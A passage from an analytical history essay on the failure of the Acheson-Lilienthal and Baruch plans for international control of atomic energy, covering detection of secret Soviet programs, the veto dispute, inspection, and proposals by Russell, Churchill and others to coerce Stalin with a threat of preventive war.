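At that rate, one reactor makes the plutonium for ten bombs in eight months. If cooling the uranium, extracting the plutonium and assembling the bombs adds three months, a government would have ten bombs after about 11 months. This is close to the consultants' figure, but the first bomb would be ready after about four months, and could be ready sooner if the seized reactor already held uranium that had been in it for weeks. The calculation assumes that the government already had a bomb design, as the Soviet Union did.

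Spreading the plants therefore had a disadvantage for the United States. In March 1946 the Soviet Union had no working reactor and was more than three years from a bomb. Under the plan, an international agency would eventually have built large plutonium reactors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union could have been months from a bomb if it seized them. In return, the United States would have known about a seizure at once and could have resumed making bombs at the same time. The consultants accepted this exchange because they expected the American lead to disappear anyway.

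The plan also required the United States to share information. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the United Nations needed for its first discussions might cut as much as a year from the five years a country would otherwise need to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would probably have gained less, since its spies had already supplied much of this information.

### A hidden mine and a hidden reactor

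Other countries would know if a government seized a plant, so a government that wanted to surprise them would build its own plants in secret. The consultants conceded that camouflage or a remote location could make any one of these plants much harder to find, but they believed that the whole effort, from mining the ore to making a threatening number of bombs, would be too large to hide.

Suppose a government joins the plan and then secretly sets out to load one reactor with 150 tons of uranium, as much as the first Soviet production reactor took. It must dig 7,500 to 15,000 tons of ore containing 1 to 2 percent uranium. Over three years, that is 7 to 14 tons, or a few truckloads, a day. It builds the reactor while the mine is working, starts it at the end of the third year and has a bomb a year later. This is roughly the schedule the Soviet Union followed from August 1945.

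| Time since the start | What the government does | What the authority might notice | Warning time if it finds out then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | Opens the mine | A working mine or radioactive waste rock, if its geologists visit | Nearly four years |
| Second year | Makes uranium metal and pure graphite, and begins the reactor | Unusual orders for chemicals, scientists who stop publishing, a large guarded building site | Two to three years |
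| End of third year | Starts the reactor | Warm water downstream, since the reactor needs constant cooling | About a year |
| Second half of fourth year | Extracts the plutonium and makes the bomb | Radioactive gases near the extraction plant | A few months or less |
| End of fourth year | Tests the bomb | Radioactive dust in the air, even from abroad | None |

The mine would be the best place to catch the government, because discovery there would leave the most time and need no further proof. But the mine would be a small operation. Geologists would probably find it in a district already known for uranium, but they might miss it inside a gold or copper mine, or in an area they had already surveyed and ruled out. By the second year the program would involve more people and factories, but the evidence would be less direct. The plan does not forbid a factory to make very pure calcium, so the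 authority would have to infer the reactor from it. Work on the bomb's design, which needs mainly a laboratory and some explosives, could stay hidden throughout.

The actual Soviet program shows that such clues can be enough. By June 1947, 26 months before the Soviet test, American analysts had inferred from the calcium made at Bitterfeld that the Soviet Union was building two large reactors. This was legal in 1947 but would have violated the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, and nobody would have needed to estimate Soviet ore reserves to decide whether it mattered. But the evidence came from informants, and a government evading a treaty would have tried harder to hide its orders.

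Old stocks of uranium were a more serious gap. If the Soviet Union had declared only part of the uranium it had taken from Germany, it could have loaded a secret reactor without opening a mine. The authority would not have received the earliest warning in the table, and would have had to find the reactor or trace the missing uranium through German factory records. Barnard and colleagues urged the authority to take control of raw materials first, and thought a quick start would reduce the need for burdensome inspection. But by March 1946 it was already too late to take control before the Soviet Union had a stock of uranium.

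The consultants also promised only that the plan would reveal a program large enough to be a threat. Ten bombs from a secret reactor may change little when several countries already have bombs, but they would give their owner a new atomic monopoly if everyone else had given theirs up.

### The access that the plan required

Finding a secret mine early depended on letting foreign geologists travel through the Soviet Union, which covered more than 22 million square kilometers. The consultants hoped to limit the geologists' access from the start and narrow it as areas were ruled out, but the authority would keep the right to return to any region. To inspect other suspicious sites, the authority would have to present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to admit inspectors. The consultants offered this only as an idea to explore. Each month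 spent on the case would shorten the warning time, and if the government refused the request, the authority would be left without proof.

Wu reports that Conant and Groves, both members of Acheson's own committee, thought the consultants had played down the need for inspection, and that Conant considered freedom of access vital. McCloy, another member, wondered whether the plan might be a way to open up Soviet society. Acheson replied that an agreement on atomic energy could not settle the basic political conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union.

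Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam as saying that travel within the Soviet Union was never as limited as between 1946 and 1954. Ulam thinks the government mainly wanted to hide how weak the war had left the country. If so, Stalin had reason to keep the geologists out even without a bomb program to conceal, and a Soviet refusal of access would not have proved that one existed.

In the United Nations negotiations, most members of the commission asked for much more access than the consultants had proposed. The majority's reports called for unimpeded entry to every participating country, aerial surveys, and warrants for searching suspicious sites. The Soviet Union would agree only to periodic inspections of declared plants, and it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country. On those terms, the authority would not have seen the hidden mine or the hidden reactor in the example. Its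 first reliable evidence might have been radioactive dust from the test, which American aircraft could collect without any agreement.

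## Penalties, the veto and the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan

Detecting a secret bomb program would help only if other countries then stopped it. Barnard and colleagues left enforcement out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to Wu, Conant had told them that punishment was a matter for the Security Council, the United Nations body that can authorize military action. In their discussions, they expected a violation to lead to war. One participant imagined the ruler of fictional Ruritania sending soldiers to seize one of the authority's plants. The other members would then attack Ruritania with conventional weapons, starting with the plant, before he could finish a bomb.

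### What Baruch changed

Baruch, who was 75, had the trust of Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch put in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. Baruch did not intend to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He thought their plan would only provide warning of a bomb, which might come as little as three months ahead, and he wanted the treaty to guarantee punishment for violators. Lilienthal conceded that the plan offered only a warning, but he and Acheson answered that absolute security was impossible.

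Truman sided with Baruch, who presented the American proposals to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, Baruch asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed
- interfering with the authority's work
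- running a dangerous project without a license

Baruch also proposed removing the veto over these penalties. The Security Council had 11 members and needed seven votes to act, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block a decision to punish. Baruch argued that there was no time for long discussion, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

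The proposal departed from earlier American policy. During the 1945 negotiations over the United Nations Charter, the American government had insisted on having a veto because it would not let an international body send American troops to war without its consent.

### Who would disarm first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on June 19 with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order of steps. It would ban atomic weapons first and work out enforcement later.

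| Question | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first? | Governments sign a treaty that creates the authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium | Governments sign a treaty that bans making and using atomic bombs |
| When does the United States share its technical knowledge? | In stages, as the authority needs it | After a committee has made recommendations on exchanging scientific information |
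| When does it stop making bombs? | Once the control system works and penalties are in place | When the ban takes effect |
| When does it give up its existing bombs? | At the same stage, on terms that the treaty would set | Within three months |
| When does international supervision begin? | Before the United States disarms | After the ban, once a second committee has proposed a method |
| Who punishes violators? | The Security Council, without a veto | Each government, within its own borders; the Security Council keeps its veto |

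Baruch put no date on any of the American steps. Acheson's committee had not set one either, and had stated that its plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or at any specific time. Bush had pointed out to the committee that the United States was sending its army home while the Soviet Union was keeping its own, so giving up the monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. The consultants had wanted to leave stages out of their writing because they feared that including them would show distrust. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

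The best-known criticism of this order came from Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, who had been Roosevelt's vice president. In a July 23 letter to the president (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*), he urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held much stronger cards, including a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both of its cards at once, after which the United States would decide whether to go on with the game.

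The letter became public in September, and Truman asked Wallace to resign. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch told a press conference on October 2 that Wallace's account of the plan was either misinformation or "complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had caused the deadlock.

Baruch had a point about the wording, since he had proposed that the treaty fix the stages in advance, or at least the way of moving from one to the next, so the United States could not simply have stopped when it liked. But Wallace was right about the order. The uranium survey came first, and it would have revealed the Soviet Union's uranium deposits immediately and much about its atomic program soon after, since geologists who found a uranium mine would want to know where the ore was going. The majority on the United Nations commission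 later proposed that the commission itself, where the Soviet Union could count on two of the 12 votes, should decide when each stage was complete.

Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed on how to look for Soviet ones. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that earlier weapons bans had failed. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 newspaper report on Papers Past, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, and that all the major states had gone on researching them.

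The American sacrifice would have been smaller than it sounds, however. In a 1947 debate, the Soviet delegates agreed that the fissile material from dismantled bombs should be kept for peaceful use, but their text did not say who would control it. If the material had stayed in the United States, American engineers could have put it back into bombs long before the Soviet Union could have built its first one.

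This is a commitment problem, in which two sides cannot reach an agreement because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once the balance of power has shifted. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its program and revealed its uranium, and would then have had to trust a stronger United States to disarm. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed and then had to trust the Soviet Union to accept inspectors. A timetable in which both sides gave something up at each stage would have reduced the problem but could not have removed it, because the Americans would always have known how to build a bomb and run the plants.

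### From the first speeches to the December vote

In July 1946 the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Wallace listed the tests among the actions that made American talk of peace look insincere. Also in July, Gromyko said the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether control was possible. In October the committee reported that it had found no technical reason why control could not work. Its Soviet member called this conclusion hypothetical because the information behind it was so limited.

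Soviet leaders followed the talks closely. Historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that autumn. On October 12 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose any kind of verification. On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly, and that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

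In November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed. This was a change from June, when Gromyko had suggested only a committee to study the matter. But Molotov placed the inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Soviet government still wanted the ban to come first.

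Baruch's team had by then decided to force a decision on principles. Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) records that Acheson agreed on November 8 that the American side should begin with the fundamentals of international control rather than the easy questions. Baruch submitted his proposals for the commission's final report on December 5. They included a finding, which Gromyko relayed to Moscow in a telegram of December 19, that a treaty that only banned atomic weapons could not protect the countries that obeyed it.

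Even some of the governments that supported the plan were uneasy about giving up the veto. The commission's first report (United Nations, 1946) shows that its working committee agreed on most of the general findings and recommendations but not on the clause denying every government a veto over the authority's work. Baruch insisted on the principle, and the final text ruled out any veto that would protect a willful violator. At the end of December, less than a week after the Soviet reactor F-1 started up, ten members voted for the report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal".

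The talks went on without much purpose for almost three more years. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments, which the majority rejected. In the summer of 1948 it vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

### What removing the veto would have achieved

Acheson objected that the promise of certain punishment could not be kept. Most possible violators were small countries that the great powers could coerce with or without a treaty. But Americans were worried about the Soviet Union, and punishing it meant a world war. No voting rule could make governments fight such a war or stop them. The journalist Walter Lippmann made the same objection in print. Wallace considered the dispute over the veto irrelevant, because once a country had broken the treaty, the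 others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war.

Baruch accepted that punishment might mean war, and he thought the treaty should therefore say so in advance. Countries had broken promises to disarm before, and he thought Americans would be deceiving themselves if they gave up the bomb in return for another promise without a penalty. A known penalty might also deter a government from cheating. Among the military chiefs, Dwight Eisenhower of the Army and Chester Nimitz of the Navy doubted that the penalties would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz of the Air Forces supported them.

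After a discussion with Oppenheimer in April 1946, Baruch's deputy, Hancock, wrote that he doubted Americans would easily bring themselves to attack with atomic bombs "because some foreign nation gets off the reservation", and called this the crux of the issue. He wrote that everyone had known what Germany and Japan were doing before the war, and that the United States would probably not have fought them even if it had been told officially.

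Suppose that the plan is in force in 1952, the United States has given up its bombs, and inspectors find a secret reactor in the Urals that the Soviet government refuses to close. If the veto still exists, the Soviet Union blocks any action by the Security Council, but the other members can declare the treaty broken, start making bombs again and go to war on their own. Without the veto, the United States and six other members vote to punish the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still has its army and its reactor, and it trades too little with the West for an embargo to stop it, so the same governments must still decide whether to fight.

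The vote would have some value, because it would make joining in easier for other countries. In June 1950 the Security Council recommended that members help South Korea against the North Korean invasion. The motion received exactly the seven votes it needed, and it passed only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the meetings. Fifteen other countries eventually sent combat troops to fight alongside the Americans. But Truman had ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the vote, and the enemy was North Korea, not the Soviet Union.

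The American delegation had also found a way to get much of this benefit without touching the veto. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter lets countries defend themselves and each other against an armed attack without waiting for a vote. In a memorandum to the commission in July 1946, the Americans suggested that the new treaty could define an armed attack to include some of the steps that come before the use of an atomic bomb. The December report contained a version of this idea. According to a press summary reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defense. With that provision in the treaty, a group of countries could have acted lawfully against a Soviet violation even if the Soviet delegate used the veto in the Security Council.

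The veto clause therefore added little to the plan's security, and it made the plan easier to refuse. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted in the United Nations, and the veto was its only protection there. The United States had little to fear from a majority vote, since most members were its allies or depended on its help. Wu cites the arms control expert Bernhard Bechhoefer, who thought the clause allowed the Soviet Union to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter instead of explaining why he would not admit inspectors.

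American officials did not hold to the principle for long either. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of armed force, because none would let others send its troops into battle.

By then the United States had passed up a chance to narrow the dispute. One of the Soviet amendments of 1947 would have let the control authority decide inspection matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked what those cases were. The answer would at least have shown whether the Soviet Union objected to majority rule in general or only to majority votes about war.

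### Why inspection threatened the Soviet Union

Even without the dispute over the veto, the two governments would have had to agree on how much inspectors could see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is usually the main obstacle to limiting arms. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but what they reveal may also help an enemy attack it. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow as much inspection as the other needs.

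In 1946 the United States needed a lot of inspection, because a secret mine or reactor could be anywhere in the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union could safely allow very little. It had no atomic bombs, its cities and industry had suffered enormous damage, and secrecy was one of its few defenses against American bombers. Geologists looking for uranium would also have seen railways, airfields and factories. The aerial surveys that the majority wanted would have produced the kind of photographs bomber crews need to find targets. Wu notes that foreign inspectors could have shown the Soviet Union's enemies which strengths to attack and which weaknesses to exploit.

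The order of steps in the American plan made inspection more dangerous for the Soviet Union, which would have been exposed to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union would have been safer admitting them after the bombs were gone, but the United States would not give up its bombs until the inspectors had done their work.

Later agreements fit the argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their numbers of missile launchers, which each could count by satellite. Each side already knew from satellite photographs where the other's launchers were, so checking the agreement exposed very little new information. There were no satellites in 1946, and photographs from space would not have revealed uranium hidden in a warehouse.

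But the fear of exposing targets cannot explain the whole Soviet position. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before any inspectors arrived, so letting them in would have been much less dangerous. If targets had been the only concern, the Soviet Union could have offered thorough inspection at that point. Instead it offered periodic visits to declared plants, and the commission's majority complained that the Soviet Union had virtually ignored the problem of secret ones. Soviet leaders may have feared that the Americans would quickly rebuild their bombs or, as Ulam thought, that foreigners would see how weak the war had left the country. They may also have wanted to keep a secret bomb program.

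### Whether a better offer could have succeeded

Some historians have seen the failure as a great missed opportunity. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded in putting the bomb under international control. That depends on whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that left him without a bomb of his own.

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin would not. His crash program was already ten months old when Baruch spoke, and he never slowed it down for the negotiations. Holloway concludes that Stalin's attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining any political advantage from its monopoly, and for that he only needed to criticize the Baruch Plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later,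 Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was recalling this in old age and may not have known what Stalin thought in 1946, but his account agrees with what Stalin did.

In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that after Hiroshima Stalin was determined to have the bomb and would not have entrusted Soviet security to an international authority that the United States was likely to dominate. They also think the Canadian spy scandal of February 1946 made it much harder for Truman to offer terms that required trust.

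The American government was hardly more willing to take risks. Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon* takes its title from Baruch's remark that a country needs more than words before it gives up "any winning weapons". Herken traces much of the American confidence to Groves's view of Soviet uranium. That confidence gave officials little reason to make concessions in 1946. If they had known that the Soviet Union would test a bomb in three years, they would have found a compromise more attractive, although some might have preferred to threaten the Soviet Union while they still could.

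Soviet acceptance of the plan might have embarrassed Washington. Bechhoefer reports that by January 1947 the United States had demobilized so far that carrying out the plan would have left it "naked". The Senate would also have had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, after years of hearing that the bomb made up for the size of the Soviet army.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, removing any one would not have changed the result. Dropping the veto clause was the easiest change, since Acheson and Lilienthal had both opposed it, but the disputes over inspection and the order of steps would have remained. A dated timetable, such as Wallace wanted, would have made the American offer fairer without making the Soviet Union any more open. According to a newspaper report of his letter (*Wallace Again*, Papers Past), Wallace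 accepted that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up.

A larger bargain might have dealt with more of the causes. Wu cites the historian Joseph Lieberman's suggestion that the Soviet Union might have admitted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. This would have addressed the Soviet fear of invasion. But by 1946 the Soviet Union already controlled most of the region, so Stalin would have been giving up his secrecy, and probably his bomb, for something he largely had. The bargain would have had a better chance with a Soviet leader who feared the United States less or cared less about having the same weapons, but that would require a much bigger change to history than Truman choosing another negotiator.

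The most promising alternative came earlier, before either government had taken a public position. In his memorandum of September 11, 1945, Stimson proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly, without first putting the matter before a large group of countries. The United States would offer to stop making bombs and set aside those it had if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to make any and all three agreed not to use a bomb without the others' consent. Stalin would have had to concede much less than under Baruch's plan, which started with a survey of Soviet uranium and the loss of the veto. But Stimson's terms included no inspection, so Stalin could have accepted them and continued his own program in secret while the American plants stood idle.

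## Whether a threat of war could have stopped the Soviet program

Stalin would not give up his bomb program in return for American promises, but he might have given it up to avoid an American attack. While only the United States had the bomb, several prominent people in Britain and the United States proposed demanding Soviet concessions under threat of war. Truman never sent such an ultimatum. Whether one would have worked depends on what Stalin would have lost by giving in and whether he would have believed the threat.

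### What Bertrand Russell proposed

The best-known proposal came from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison in 1918 for writing against the First World War. Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* explains that Russell had nevertheless supported the war against Hitler, and that he thought countries building a world government might have to fight a state that refused to join.

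On September 1, 1945, Russell wrote to a friend that only an American war on the Soviet Union within two years could save the world, but he called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". By October, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he was advocating war if the Soviet Union refused to join an international confederation that controlled atomic weapons. If it still refused after having time to consider, he wrote, "a casus belli [ground for war] would not be difficult to find".

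Russell repeated the idea for more than two years. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) reports that Russell told the Royal Empire Society in December 1947 that a Western alliance should invite the Soviet Union to join and tell it that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He thought the Soviet government would probably give way. If it did not, he expected a short war that the world could survive.

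The case for threatening war is strongest if two hostile powers with atomic bombs are bound to fight eventually. At Westminster School in London in November 1948, Russell said that if Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterward, or submit. Fighting early was the least bad of these, and a successful threat would be better still because it would avoid war. But Russell was too sure that a war was coming. In an article that April, he had ranked a stable division of the world between the two sides as the best outcome and judged it unlikely, but this is roughly what happened over the next forty years.

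Bertrand Russell's confidence that the Soviet Union would give way faded in 1948, after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In March he declined to predict how the Soviets would respond to a threat. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected such a war to destroy civilization in Western Europe for centuries but still thought the war worthwhile.

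Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. When newspapers reported the Westminster talk as a call for immediate war, he denied calling for it. In 1951 he admitted in print that he had once hoped threats would make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter in 1954. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In his autobiography he claimed that he had forgotten his earlier view.

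Blitz concludes that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to avoid war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today. Perkins calls Russell's policy a conditional form of preventive war. Both scholars think the early denials were accurate if they meant only that Russell had not urged an immediate attack.

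The distinction matters more for judging Russell's intentions than for judging the policy, because if the Soviet Union had refused, the war that followed would have been preventive. Russell accepted this in the 1959 interview when he said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". His claim to have forgotten is hard to believe, because he had described the policy in print only two years before the 1953 denial.

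### Churchill's demands and Eliot's deadline

Churchill began thinking about atomic threats as soon as he heard about the Trinity test. *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55* (Ruane, 2023) quotes him as saying in July 1945 that if Stalin insisted on having his way, "we can just blot out Moscow". He lost office that month. As leader of the opposition he kept such ideas private, because the Labour government could have accused him of warmongering.

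In 1947 Churchill told the Canadian prime minister, William Mackenzie King, that the United States should demand a democratic settlement for all of Europe and threaten to destroy Moscow and other Soviet cities. In April 1948 he similarly proposed to the American ambassador in London, Lewis Douglas, that the Soviet Union be told to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities" (Douglas (1948), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Under Secretary*). ICIJ's *Churchill urged US to ‘wipe out’ Moscow with A-bomb* (2014), an excerpt from a book by Thomas Maier, cites FBI records that describe Churchill as favoring a first strike. King's and Douglas's accounts are closer to the source, and both describe an ultimatum.

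Churchill believed that war would become certain once the Soviet Union had the bomb, which made waiting dangerous. A threat seemed fairly safe to him because he also believed that Soviet leaders understood only force and would yield to it. Douglas agreed that only a show of resolve would stop the Soviet Union, but he saw "practical infirmities" in Churchill's proposal to threaten war. He preferred to rebuild Western Europe and demonstrate Western solidarity, which he thought might deter the Soviet Union even after it had the bomb.

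Churchill's demand was about territory, not atomic energy. A withdrawal from eastern Germany would have been easy to see, and the Soviet Union would have lost the uranium mines in Saxony, but by April 1948 it was too late for that loss to prevent the first bomb.

The Harvard Crimson's *War with Russia discussed by George Fielding Eliot* reports that in his 1949 book, *If Russia Strikes*, the American military writer ruled out peace with the existing Soviet rulers. He gave the West three years to decide to attack if the attack was to succeed. Eliot saw that delay would let the United States arm its European allies but would also give the Soviet Union time to develop atomic weapons. The reviewer thought the book was mainly guesswork. If taken as an estimate of how long the monopoly would last, three years was far too long, because the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949.

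### When a threat works

A government gives in to a threat if complying costs it less than it expects to lose by refusing. For Stalin, the condition would have been:

cost of complying < believed chance of attack × cost of the attack

Even a terrible threat can fail if its target thinks it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Stalin rated the loss from a devastating atomic attack at 100 and the loss from ending his program and admitting inspectors at 30. He would give in if he thought the chance of an attack was above 30 percent. If he thought there was only a 10 percent chance that Truman would act, his expected loss from refusing would be 10, less than the 30 from giving in, so he would refuse.

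Stalin would also have asked whether the United States really preferred war to a Soviet bomb. Suppose that American and allied losses, on a separate scale, would be 50 in a 1948 war and 400 in a later war between two atomic powers. Carrying out the threat would make sense only if a Soviet bomb created more than a one-in-eight chance of the later war. If Soviet engineers could rebuild after a defeat, so that the early war only halved the danger, the chance would have to be above one in four.

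Much of the disagreement about an ultimatum concerned this probability. Churchill thought the later war was certain. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing the Soviet Union, thought its leaders felt no need to hurry because they expected communism to win in the end. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008) partly attributes the lack of serious interest in preventive war to Kennan's view that Stalin was much less adventurous than Hitler.

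It can make sense to threaten a war that is not worth fighting. Suppose the chance of a later war is 10 percent, so the expected harm from accepting a Soviet bomb is 40. An ultimatum with an 80 percent chance of success would reduce the expected harm to 10, even if the United States went to war after a refusal. Blitz finds a similar argument in the ethicist R. M. Hare. But if Stalin refused, the United States would have to choose between a war with a harm of 50 and a Soviet bomb with an expected harm of 40. It would do better to back down, and if Stalin could work this out, he would have no reason to comply.

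In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon argues that making such a threat publicly makes it more believable, because the leader will suffer politically at home for backing down. But a public threat is also harder for the target to give in to. Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put the Kremlin's prestige at stake, so that "it cannot afford to yield" even if yielding was sensible. A private ultimatum would have been easier for Stalin to accept, but also easier for Truman to abandon.

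### Why giving in would have been dangerous

War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments may still fail to reach one. The first is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reasons to exaggerate both. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one government can't credibly promise to keep the settlement.

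Stalin faced a commitment problem, because giving up the bomb program would have left him less able to resist the next demand. Truman could have promised to make no more demands, but nothing would have held him or a later president to the promise. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Stalin was making the demands. The Soviet Union wanted some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared that Stalin would use the concession to press for more, and he attacked.

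Stalin had reason to expect that giving in to one demand would lead to others, even though the men proposing them did not speak for the American government. Russell wanted the Soviet Union to accept international control and join a world confederation, and Churchill wanted its army out of eastern Germany. In March 1946 George Earle, a former American diplomat, publicly proposed an ultimatum telling the Soviet Union to "get back to her own country" or face atomic bombs, as the Gisborne Herald's *Soviet Danger to U.S* (1946) reported.

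In the example, suppose Stalin thinks that complying would bring an even chance of another demand, which would mean a further loss of 60. His expected loss from complying then rises by 30. The table also shows the case in which he expects American bombers to do only half as much damage.

| What Stalin expects | Cost of complying | Cost of an attack | Chance of attack needed to make him yield |
|---|---:|---:|---|
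| Devastating attack, no further demands | 30 | 100 | Above 30 percent |
| Weaker attack, no further demands | 30 | 50 | Above 60 percent |
| Devastating attack, even chance of another demand | 60 | 100 | Above 60 percent |
| Weaker attack, even chance of another demand | 60 | 50 | He refuses even if attack is certain |

In the last case, a more convincing threat would not have helped. The United States would have had to threaten more damage or make compliance safer. It could have offered to give up its own bombs at the same time, but a similar bargain had just failed at the United Nations.

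In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a threat of preventive war can stop a country from seeking nuclear weapons if its rival would detect the program and would rather fight than let it succeed. If the country can hide its program, it may risk arming anyway. In *Nuclear Politics* (2017), they attribute American restraint toward the Soviet program mainly to how much the United States stood to lose in a preventive war. The Soviet army could have retaliated without atomic bombs by overrunning much of Western Europe.

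### How the Soviet Union behaved under the monopoly

American officials had expected the bomb to help them in negotiations. Stimson had believed since at least March 1945 that it would add great power to American diplomacy, according to Gill's *Cold War Origins*, a review of the historian Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy*. The first test came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to discuss peace treaties. At a reception, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he would use it if Molotov did not stop stalling.

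Molotov did not become more flexible, and the conference ended without an agreement. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and accepted token changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria. Stalin agreed at that meeting to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, but the commission had no power to stop his program. Stimson had already changed his mind by September, when he warned Truman in a memorandum that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust.

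Iran looks more like a success. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed past the agreed deadline of March 2, 1946. Iran complained to the Security Council with American support, and the Soviet Union announced later that month that it would withdraw. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran's prime minister had also offered the Soviet Union a share in an oil company. In May Stalin explained the withdrawal in a letter to the leader of the separatists he had supported there, writing that keeping troops in Iran gave Britain and the United States an excuse to keep theirs in other countries. The letter does not mention the bomb, but it is not conclusive, because Stalin was justifying himself to an ally he had abandoned.

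In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal to the Soviet Union. Newspapers described them as the kind of aircraft that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but none of the planes sent could carry one. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the transport planes supplying the city, which would have risked war, but it kept the roads and railways closed for another ten months. Stalin ended the blockade after the airlift had shown it could supply the city. The B-29s may have helped protect the airlift, but they did not force him to reopen the roads and railways.

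In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway concludes that the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because its leaders did not want to look weak. This fits Soviet conduct at the 1945 London foreign ministers' meeting and during the Berlin blockade well, and it helps explain why Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own program.

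None of these crises fully tested an ultimatum, because the United States never threatened to bomb Soviet cities if the Soviet Union missed a deadline. Soviet leaders might have taken an explicit threat much more seriously than a joke at a reception or a few squadrons in England. But giving up the bomb program would have been a far larger concession than withdrawing from northern Iran. Stalin could leave Iran and try again elsewhere, but he saw the bomb as the way to end his vulnerability to such threats.

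### Whether nuclear superiority gives the power to coerce

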